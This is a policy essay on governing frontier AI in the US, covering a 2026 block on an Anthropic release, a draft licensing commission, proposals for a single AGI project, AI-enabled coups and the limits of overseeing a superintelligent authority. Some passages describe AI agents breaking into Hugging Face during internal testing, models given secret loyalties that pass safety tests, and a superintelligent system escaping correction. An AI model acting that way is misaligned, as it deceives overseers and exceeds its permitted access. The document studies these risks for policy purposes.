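These arguments support an emergency order better than they support what followed. The need to hide the jailbreak mostly disappeared once Anthropic had blocked it, but the government still did not publish its evidence or reasons. The framework is mainly a procedure, so the government could publish companies' deadlines and rights while keeping the test questions secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests public screening criteria based on computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether they faced a review. Voters also cannot hold the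 president responsible for decisions they never hear about.

Critics also worry about favouritism. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute with the company, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly delay one company's model to help a competitor. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against a simple vendetta towards Anthropic, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. But that evidence is weaker because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that refused.

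Whether this is a licensing system depends on what happens when a company refuses. Anthropic refused in June and lost its models for more than two weeks. An administration official told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government first. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have declined at least part of the NSA's request without punishment so far, but that request did not involve a release. A list of the models the government has reviewed, delayed or asked companies to change would be much better evidence, but no such list is public.

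### The seven questions applied

The government has shown that it can stop a release within hours, but making officials explain why they stopped one release or allowed another is much harder.

1. **Who can remove the leaders?** The president can, without giving a reason, because none of the main officials has for-cause protection. (*Slaughter* therefore changed little here.) CAISI's staff have lost two directors this year. The White House has never fully explained why Burns had to leave.

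2. **Who pays?** Congress funds CAISI, but cutting its budget would punish the testers for decisions made elsewhere. Anthropic has promised staff and "a significant compute allocation" to support government testing. This would help an underfunded unit but could make it dependent on a company it tests. The size of the contribution is not public.

3. **What else must the agency do?** The Commerce Department promotes American business, and the executive order aims to speed up AI as well as make it safer. The NSA has its own use for models that are good at hacking. There is no public evidence on whether these interests have changed a decision about a release.

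4. **Who can see its work?** Officials and some of the companies can. The public cannot read the framework, the NSA's threshold or CAISI's recent assessments. Some of this material needs to stay classified, but much of it probably does not, and it is unclear how many members of Congress have seen any of it.

5. **Who can challenge it?** A large developer can bargain with the White House, and Anthropic did so successfully. Customers have little chance in court. People who think a model is too dangerous to release have no formal way to object at all, which makes the arrangement even more one-sided than the nuclear licensing hearings of the 1970s.

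6. **Who would notice failure?** Users noticed within hours when Fable disappeared. If officials wrongly cleared a dangerous model, outsiders might find out only after an attack, and even then they might not know that anyone had reviewed it. The British institute and independent researchers may catch some mistakes, though developers can limit their access.

7. **Who can end its mandate?** Any president can revoke the executive order with a signature. The power to send another letter like Lutnick's would remain, because it rests on the department's reading of the 2018 law. Congress could narrow that law, but it would probably need enough votes to override a veto. A court might rule against the department sooner, if a company is willing to bring a case while its model is switched off.

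## Drafting a commission to license advanced AI

Congress could replace letters like Lutnick's with a law that sets out who may stop a model, on what grounds and for how long. Several existing proposals differ on whether the government should examine models itself.

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Cass Sunstein proposes a five-member body that could make rules, demand reports, fine companies and issue emergency orders. Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, calls his notes tentative and leaves open whether the commission should license models.

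Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, called in September for an agency to regulate AI, like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, according to the Hindustan Times. Later that month he announced the Human Control Over AI Act, which would also ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Auditors stationed in every leading laboratory would report to the agency, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

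The *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would rely on private verifiers. A new under secretary of commerce would license these verifiers, and the largest developers would have to hire one to assess their safety work at least every six months.

| | Sunstein's commission | Khanna's agency | FRONTIER Act |
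|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Five members, including a chair | A new federal agency | The commerce secretary and an under secretary |
| Permission before release | Undecided | Apparently, since knowingly deploying an "unauthorized system" would be a crime | No, only registration |
| Who examines models | The commission, using investigative powers | Auditors inside each laboratory | Private verifiers hired by developers |
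| Who pays | Possibly AI companies | Not specified | Developers, through registration fees and their verifiers' bills |
| Emergency power | Orders, probably with court review | "Kill switches" | Orders lasting 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| Protection from dismissal | A public promise by the president | Not specified | None |

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). As introduced, the bill would override state laws on the same subjects. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a rewrite that would let states keep stricter rules, but she had not released the text ten days later, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

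The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If President Trump vetoed an AI law, they would need votes from about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him.

### What needs a licence

A statute that borrowed from all three proposals might have ten clauses. The wording and numbers here are illustrative.

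*1. Scope. A company must follow the commission's containment rules while testing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and must hold a licence before using or releasing it. The commission may raise or lower that figure each year, and may add other models that have dangerous abilities.*

An operation is one step of arithmetic. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure but would only let officials raise it, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A rival bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would start at 10²⁵ operations and have a new Department of Artificial Intelligence adjust the figure annually, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

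The clause covers testing because some accidents happen before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model. Two days after OpenAI disclosed this, two congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department shut down dangerous systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face breach.

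Judging models by ability as well as computing power would catch a small model that could help someone design a pathogen. But a company might learn that it needs a licence only after paying to train the model.

### Members and what can protect them

*2. Members. Five members serve single ten-year terms, one of which ends every two years. No more than three may belong to the same party.*

*3. Removal. The president may dismiss a member but must publish the reasons within seven days. The commission may not grant new licences unless at least one member comes from outside the president's party.*

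On a five-member commission, a dissenter can warn Congress, as Thomas Murray did at the Atomic Energy Commission. With staggered ten-year terms, a president would normally fill two of the five seats in four years, less than a majority. But AI changes a lot in ten years, so a member appointed for knowing today's models could still be voting after that knowledge has become useless.

After the *Slaughter* ruling, Congress almost certainly cannot stop a president from dismissing the commission's members before their terms end. Sunstein suggests that the president could still promise publicly to dismiss members only for cause. Nobody could enforce that promise, and it would not commit the next president.

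A duty to publish reasons for a dismissal is probably lawful, because the president remains free to dismiss anyone. A compulsory waiting period is more doubtful. Congress requires 30 days' notice before a president removes an inspector general, but in January 2025 Trump removed more than a dozen without giving that notice. A judge later ruled the removals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general.

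Clause 3 discourages a president from firing the other party's members by requiring the commission to stop granting licences if that happens, which would anger the AI companies. Courts might strike down the clause as an indirect penalty for using the removal power. The clause would also let the Senate halt licensing by refusing to confirm any nominees.

Civil service rules could protect the technical staff, but the majority in *Slaughter* left their position unclear. Requiring the commission to publish any staff finding that it overrules is safer because it does not restrict dismissals. However, staff who fear for their jobs may write weaker findings.

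The legally safest option is a separate inspectorate that reports to Congress. It would test models and publish the results but have no say over licences, and *Slaughter* left room for independent bodies of that kind.

State attorneys general are another check, and the president cannot dismiss them. The FRONTIER Act would let them receive safety reports and sue developers. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. A president who wanted to protect a company could have the Justice Department file a weak case first. Congress could prevent this by letting the state case continue.

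### Money and access

*4. Funding. Congress sets the budget for three years at a time, and licence holders repay it through fixed fees.*

Three-year budgets would make it harder for companies to punish the commission through friendly legislators, as happened to the Federal Trade Commission in 1980, but they would also give Congress less control. Its fees should not depend on how many licences the commission grants or how fast it works, because the Food and Drug Administration's experience suggests that deadlines agreed with industry can damage safety reviews.

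The draft law that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times CAISI's regular budget. If six companies split that amount equally, each would pay about $17 million, a tiny fraction of what they spend on training. The Treasury should cover any shortfall, so that the commission does not lose a sixth of its income when it refuses one company a licence.

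*5. Access. The commission's staff may test any covered model, with and without its safeguards, and may read the company's own test results. If the commission uses private verifiers, it chooses and pays them.*

Private verifiers have advantages. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensing them keeps the rules flexible because Congress does not have to write technical standards into law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods and wants the government to revoke the licences of those whose work fails. Private firms can also pay staff more than the government does.

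The FRONTIER Act's weak point is that developers choose their own verifiers. Verifiers would have to be independent of the industry and send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. But nothing in the bill stops a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one. American savings banks could likewise choose between regulators before 2008. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct.

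*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good evidence for a different arrangement. It describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their pollution auditors, who often reported dirty plants as clean. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditors chosen and paid by AI companies would have the same conflict of interest, although rechecking their work would be less reliable because AI safety is harder to measure than pollution.

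*6. Publication. The commission publishes each decision within 14 days, with its reasons, the staff's findings and any dissent. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, but must give them to the inspectorate.*

This clause would prevent a repeat of June 2026, when the public had only Anthropic's account of CAISI's findings. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would get redacted assessments, and only officials could ask for a review of the redactions. Wider publication also carries a risk, because attackers and rival companies can learn from even a careful summary.

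### When to block a model

*7. Emergency orders. The chair may block a model for 45 days if staff estimate that it would add more than a 0.4 per cent chance of a $50 billion disaster in that time. The full commission may renew the order only on new evidence that the risk is still above the limit.*

The 0.4 per cent comes from comparing expected costs. Blocking a model is worthwhile if:

added chance of disaster × cost of disaster > cost of blocking

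Suppose blocking a model for 45 days costs $200 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. Dividing $200 million by $50 billion gives 0.4 per cent, or 1 in 250. The limit changes a great deal with the two costs:

| Cost of blocking | $5 billion disaster | $50 billion disaster | $500 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $200 million | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
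| $1 billion | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |

The highest limit in the table is 2,000 times the lowest. Experts can help estimate lost sales or the number of people an attack might kill, but they cannot settle how much weight those deaths should get. A disaster that killed 4,000 people would cost $50 billion if officials valued each life at $12.5 million, which is close to the figures US agencies use. Someone who thinks 4,000 deaths at once are ten times worse than 4,000 separate accidents would lower the limit to 0.04 per cent. People also disagree about how to count deaths abroad, or patients who would have benefited from research done with the blocked model.

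Elected legislators should make these choices and write the limit into law. Otherwise officials could make them privately and present the result as a technical finding. The FRONTIER Act does this only in part. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, but it sets no probability. Under the Act, verifiers also judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, which leaves much of the value judgement to private firms.

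A number in a statute can give a false sense of precision. Staff might put the risk anywhere between 0.05 and 2 per cent, and a chair could pick whichever end supported the decision they wanted. The law should specify which estimate counts. It could allow the first order if the upper estimate is above the limit, but allow a renewal only if the middle estimate is too.

Emergency orders should expire quickly because most of them, even when justified, may turn out to be false alarms. Suppose staff hear of a flaw that has a 10 per cent chance of being real and, if real, would add a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The added risk is 0.5 per cent, so the chair should block the model even though the flaw probably does not exist. A few weeks of testing could show whether it does. Without an expiry date, officials embarrassed by a false alarm could leave the order in place.

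### Appeal, outside review and expiry

*8. Appeal. A company may challenge an emergency order in court immediately, and the court must rule within 14 days. Anyone may object to a licence, and the commission must answer in writing. No official may use another law to block a model on safety or security grounds.*

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company contesting an order would first have to ask the Commerce Department for a hearing. No judge could review the order during its first stage of up to 45 days, except on constitutional claims. Faster court review carries some risk because a judge who misunderstands the evidence could release a harmful model. Letting outsiders object to licences allows people who think a model is too dangerous to be heard, but competitors could use objections to slow a rival.

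One of the bill's best features is that its emergency procedure would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could avoid that procedure by giving another reason, such as foreign access, so the last sentence of clause 8 also covers security grounds.

*9. Outside review. The inspectorate re-tests a random third of licensed models each year and publishes any disagreement with the commission.*

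The Lewis review of the 1975 reactor safety study began two years after the study came out. Regular re-testing would be much quicker, but it would need a second group of specialists in a field where the government struggles to hire one group.

*10. Expiry. The Act lapses after five years unless Congress renews it. Existing licences and their conditions continue for one more year.*

The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes a three-year limit on state AI laws, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). An expiry date would force Congress to update the rules, but it would also help anyone who prefers no law. Those were the people under surveillance in the case of Section 702, but here they would be the companies, which could spend the fifth year lobbying for delay. The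 extra year gives Congress time to act after a missed deadline.

### Testing the draft

A president who wanted no regulation could dismiss the commission's members and appoint people, including a compliant member of the other party, who would approve everything. The inspectorate would keep publishing and the states could still sue, so voters would at least find out. The draft does not solve this, and after *Slaughter* perhaps no American statute can. The draft works better against a president who wants to punish one company, because the emergency procedure requires a published finding and a quick court ruling.

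Members of a captured commission might ignore their staff's warnings because they expect to work for AI companies. Clause 6 would reveal the overruled findings, and the re-tests would show whether the staff had been right. These checks would fail if the inspectors hoped for the same jobs. Members and inspectors should therefore be barred from working for licence holders for two years after they leave, and be paid enough to make the ban bearable.

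A company that finds its model can help design a pathogen might avoid a delay costing $200 million by hiding the result. If the inspectorate re-tests a third of models and detects 80 per cent of such problems in those it re-tests, the chance of getting caught is about 27 per cent. The fine would then have to exceed $750 million to make hiding the result unprofitable on average. Under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty for one false statement left uncorrected for 180 days would be at most $180 million, so hiding the result would pay even if discovery were certain.

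The draft needs a larger penalty, such as 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, which would be $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue. Even that may not be enough, because testing is getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If inspectors caught only 40 per cent of concealed problems, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion. Companies that report their own mistakes quickly should pay far less.

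Suppose a rival company reports a jailbreak that turns out to be harmless, much as critics say happened in June. Under the draft, the chair could still block the model for a few weeks. Anthropic got its models back after eighteen days, and the draft's process might not have been much faster. But the company would have known the reason for the order, and could have shown a judge that weaker models did the same thing. Having the commission compensate companies for unfounded orders would be fairer, but a chair worried about the cost might hesitate when the danger is real.

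### Would a commission stifle development?

Opponents say that any such commission would slow a technology that the country's prosperity and security depend on. Trump said in September that the companies would be "policing each other", and House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that Congress knows less about AI than the people building it. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion piece about the Sanders and Casar bill, adds that a powerful regulator could become political and that Washington is unlikely to run it competently.

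The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record makes this a serious objection, and a six-month delay could make an AI model obsolete before its release.

How much the commission must reduce risk to justify its reviews depends on how long they take. If blocking a model for 45 days costs $200 million, each day costs about $4.4 million. Reviewing ten models a year for 30 days each would then cost about $1.3 billion. To justify that, the commission would have to lower the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by about 2.7 percentage points, which is a large reduction. If it did most of its testing alongside the companies' own and added only five days per model, the cost would fall to about $220 million and the required reduction to about 0.4 points.

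Licensing should therefore delay a careful company very little. The commission should start work before training ends, use the company's own tests where it can check them, and publish any unanswered questions on a fixed date. Johnson's point about expertise is a reason to hire specialists rather than leave the decision to companies that profit from a release. The fear of politics is also reasonable, but officials have already shown they can stop a model without publishing any evidence.

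## Placing the most advanced AI under a single project

A licensing commission would leave several companies building rival models, each with a reason to hurry. Some researchers and officials would instead let one body build the most capable AI and bar everyone else from competing with it. By this they usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. Such a project would be unusually hard to hold to account, because its overseers would have no other developer to turn to and its AI could replace much of its staff.

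### The atomic monopoly proposed in 1946

A few months before Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, five consultants to the State Department proposed a worldwide nuclear monopoly. David Lilienthal chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the physics. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) called for an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Governments and companies could operate safer reactors under licence, using "denatured" fuel that supposedly could not be used in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that such denaturing is not technically possible.

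The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. They also expected an authority that did its own research to attract better scientists than one that only policed other people's research.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says little about who would control the authority. It suggests that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would supervise it roughly as congressional committees and the budget office supervised American agencies, and it leaves the details to later negotiations. This was optimistic, since the congressional committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission soon became the commission's ally.

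The consultants relied more on spreading the authority's plants among nations, so that a country that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no immediate advantage. Everyone would notice the seizure, and the country would need at least a year to make enough bombs to affect a war.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and made it tougher. His June 1946 version called for swift punishment of violators and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. It also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States could keep making bombs until a late stage. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first destroy their bombs, within three months, and that the veto remain. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained,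 which in practice ended it.

Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, argued that the veto was meaningless, because if one country broke the treaty, the others could go to war regardless of the Council's rules.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet plants to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe still find it remarkable that the idea got so far. They conclude that a frightening new technology can win support for radical schemes even among hard-headed officials, but that the support may be cynical or short-lived. They caution that this is a single case, and that the American records are much better than the Soviet ones.

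### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Governments built the first nuclear bombs, whereas private companies lead AI development. An inspector can detect uranium by its radiation, but a chip gives off no distinctive signal, and a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, but nobody has identified a similar point at which more capable AI stops being worth having.

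*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most of those analyses stress that the model fits badly. Several authors propose controlling advanced chips instead, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it can show what will not work. One author she reviews concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead.

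Her selection favours people who find the analogy useful, because she left out works that discuss it without examining a nuclear case closely. But her claim is modest enough to hold anyway, since a failed plan can be instructive even when the technologies differ.

For a central AI project, the most important difference is probably warning time. The 1946 consultants could accept the risk of a country seizing a plant because the country would then need a year to use it. A government that seized a data centre with a working model inside could use the model the same day.

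### A national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it would be wise. The president might start one under the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct where essential supplies go and require companies to accept defence contracts. He could then take so much of the computing power that nobody else could train a comparable model. Lawyers disagree about whether he could do this without Congress.

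Her main safeguard is a board of civilian technical experts whose decisions would legally bind the project. Engineers would have to convince the board that each step was safe before they trained a large model, refined it, used it inside the project or gave it access to new systems. Each approval would need more than a simple majority. She expects long pauses, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a much more advanced model is safe.

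Any technician could briefly halt a training run, as Toyota assembly-line workers can stop the line by pulling a cord. Longer halts would need approval from progressively more senior people. A separate team would estimate the risk at each stage, so that the people who wanted the next model would not also decide how dangerous it was. Staff could dispute a safety decision anonymously through a representative, using a procedure adapted from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's.

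The board is the weak point. Hastings-Woodhouse modelled its appointments on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a similar board for nuclear weapons plants, but she wrote nine months before the *Slaughter* ruling. Under that ruling, a president could probably dismiss members who voted for a pause and replace them with people who would end it.

### A joint laboratory or a consortium

Other proposals take CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and richer countries pay more. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a joint laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. This laboratory would be highly secure, whereas CERN's founding convention requires CERN to publish its results and keep out of military work.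 CERN is therefore a useful model for sharing the cost of research between countries, but of little use for keeping a dangerous product secret.

The satellite organisation Intelsat is a closer match, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance* (2025). The United States founded it with its allies in 1964, although it could have built a satellite network alone. Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system, which gave the Americans 60.1 per cent at first and at least 50.5 per cent until 1973. Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it. Permanent agreements in 1973 capped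 the American share at 40 per cent.

The philosopher William MacAskill adapted these rules in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.

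The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be in proportion to shares, except that shares bought by companies would carry no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

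The first of those two conditions may not restrain the Americans. If companies bought every share on sale and only the countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. The allies' real protection is the second condition, which would let any four of the nine founders block a major decision, but the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves it out.

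The plan also has physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country could switch the centres off, and the model's weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt them. These measures suit AI better than the 1946 plan's balance of plants, because they could stop a seized model from running. But engineers need usable weights whenever the model is running, so the United States might be able to copy them from its own data centres before anyone switched the centres off.

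MacAskill proposes that the members renegotiate within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's members got better terms in 1973, probably in part because a global satellite system needed their ground stations and business. A country that controlled AI able to do almost any job might need its partners much less.

### Would one project be safer?

MacAskill tentatively favours an international project because a clear lead would let its members slow down at dangerous moments, even if only for a few months at a time. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could set one threshold for stopping without the risk that a less careful competitor would carry on. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that scattered development may make it harder to keep safety standards high.

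One project might also be easier to guard. Suppose each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of losing its best model to spies in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. A single project would be safer even if extra attention from spies tripled its risk to 30 per cent.

A single project's lead may not last long enough to be useful. Soviet agents got inside the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded comparable security today would still leave rivals close behind. An international project could leak from more countries. Klaus Fuchs, one of the spies on the Manhattan Project, came with the British team.

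Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, also doubt that a merger would reduce the race with China. It would end competition among Western developers, but China might speed up in response, try harder to steal the model, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. They suggest that it could also be politically harder to pause a project presented to voters as a way to beat China, even with a comfortable lead.

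They tentatively conclude that centralising would be a mistake because it would concentrate too much power. Hadshar also co-wrote the Intelsat study, which recommends the model only if governments decide to have a joint project. MacAskill shares some of her worry and hesitates partly because well-regulated private development might concentrate power less.

Overseers would also lose a means of comparison. In June 2026 Anthropic answered the government's claims about a jailbreak by showing that eight other models could do the same thing. With a single project, there would have been no other models to test. A mistake in the project's methods could also affect every copy of its AI at once, with no competitor using different methods to discover it.

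### When the staff are AI systems

Employees, from the Atomic Energy Commission's engineers to Edward Snowden, have exposed many of the failures that overseers missed. A central AI project could employ far fewer people, because AI systems could do much of its research, security and administration.

Suppose each person who knows about an abuse has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 1,000 people know, the chance that somebody reports it is more than 99 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance is less than 10 per cent. Whistleblower protection would encourage those 20 to report it, but it would not increase the number of people who know.

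AI workers could in principle be better witnesses to misconduct than human workers. A project can record every instruction it gives them, and engineers could train them to refuse illegal orders or report those orders to an inspector. But the people who control the training could remove that behaviour. Somebody outside the project would need to test the models regularly and keep the records where the project's leaders could not alter them.

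Few outsiders would be able to check the project's work. Most of the expertise is in private companies, and a central project would absorb much of it or hire the companies as contractors. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes recruiting board members from CAISI and from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. These organisations are small, so if the project hired their best people too, hardly anyone would be left to check it.

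The project could also move faster than its overseers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast warning helps only if the recipient can understand and act on it quickly. A congressional committee that needs a week to arrange a hearing cannot supervise a model that improves every day. Overseers should therefore have to approve each major step before it happens, so that any delay on their part stops the project instead of letting it continue.

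### AI-enabled coups

Unlike a reactor, an advanced AI system could help the people who run it defeat their political opponents by planning their strategy, writing their propaganda and breaking into their opponents' computers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group could use such systems to seize power, even in an established democracy. Plotters have always needed other people's help. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within days after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

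Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways around this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The leaders of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into their models, so that military robots passed every safety test and later sided with the plotters. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

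A central project would make the last of these much easier, because nobody outside it would have an equally capable system. The paper recommends searching models for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to the best ones, and buying AI for critical government systems from independent suppliers. A country with only one developer could not follow the last recommendation.

The argument is a forecast, and there are good reasons to doubt parts of it. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suggest that the first project to build AGI might in effect become a world government, but they also say that bottlenecks might slow progress and competitors might soon catch up. Armed forces can keep people in charge of weapons and usually take years to replace equipment. AI systems trained to refuse illegal orders might be more dependable than soldiers, who have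 often obeyed such orders. Some critics think that losing control of AI, or letting terrorists obtain it, is more dangerous than a coup, and a single secure project might reduce those risks.

These objections make a quick coup less likely, but most of them depend on choices that a central project's leaders could influence. These leaders might decide how models treat illegal orders, for example, or advise the army on how much human control it needs. The precautions are also fairly easy to adopt. A rule that no individual can secretly change a model's instructions would be worth having even if the chance of a coup were very small.

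### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

People might eventually give some decisions to an AI system itself. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human institution, with authority over a limited task such as checking compliance with a treaty. Humans could override it and would have to renew its mandate regularly. Rost assumes that it tries to do its job, then applies six tests:

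| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens judge the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can an overseer see what it does, question it and punish it? | Fails at present, though technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, though technical progress might help |
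| Non-domination | Can people stop it from interfering with them at will? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

In discussing legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools could solve the first problem but not the second, and citizens cannot accept or reject reasons they cannot understand.

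Accountability works for central banks because its stronger parts can make up for weaker ones. A secretive bank may still have to answer questions in parliament, and the government can replace the bank's governor. Rost argues that with a superintelligent system all the parts would fail together, because each depends on the overseer's ability to judge the system's work. He therefore thinks "contingent", his label for failures that technical progress might cure, may be too mild a word here.

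Corrigibility has a precedent in the Roman dictators, who took full power in an emergency for no more than six months. Cincinnatus is said to have resigned after sixteen days. But Rome could punish a dictator who stayed on, whereas a superintelligent system would have to accept limits it could escape. Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's test of non-domination, people are unfree if someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. The system would have this kind of power over people even if it treated them kindly.

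Subsidiarity would gradually weaken. If the system did its first job well, legislatures would have good reason to give it a second, and in a crisis it might act first and get permission afterwards. Courts could enforce the limits of its mandate. Resilience is also a concern because a single system is a single point of failure, and Rost suggests that several systems checking one another might help.

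One objection is that the result follows from the definitions, because the tests come from democratic theory and a system that is by definition beyond human understanding could hardly pass them. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for central banks, the European Commission and other existing bodies. That shows the tests are not impossibly strict, but it does not fully answer the objection about legitimacy. People might be able to check some of a superintelligent system's decisions, much as a mathematician can often check a proof she could never have found. Decisions about whose interests should come first would be much harder to check.

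A central project run by people would not necessarily fail all these tests, because citizens could still question its directors and dismiss them. But if those directors relied on AI advice that nobody else could evaluate, their overseers would face much the same problem. To check the advice, the overseers would need an equally capable AI system from a developer the project did not control. They could ask a competitor if several companies were licensed, but with a single project they would need a second team with its own models, computing power and budget, which would mean giving up part of the monopoly.
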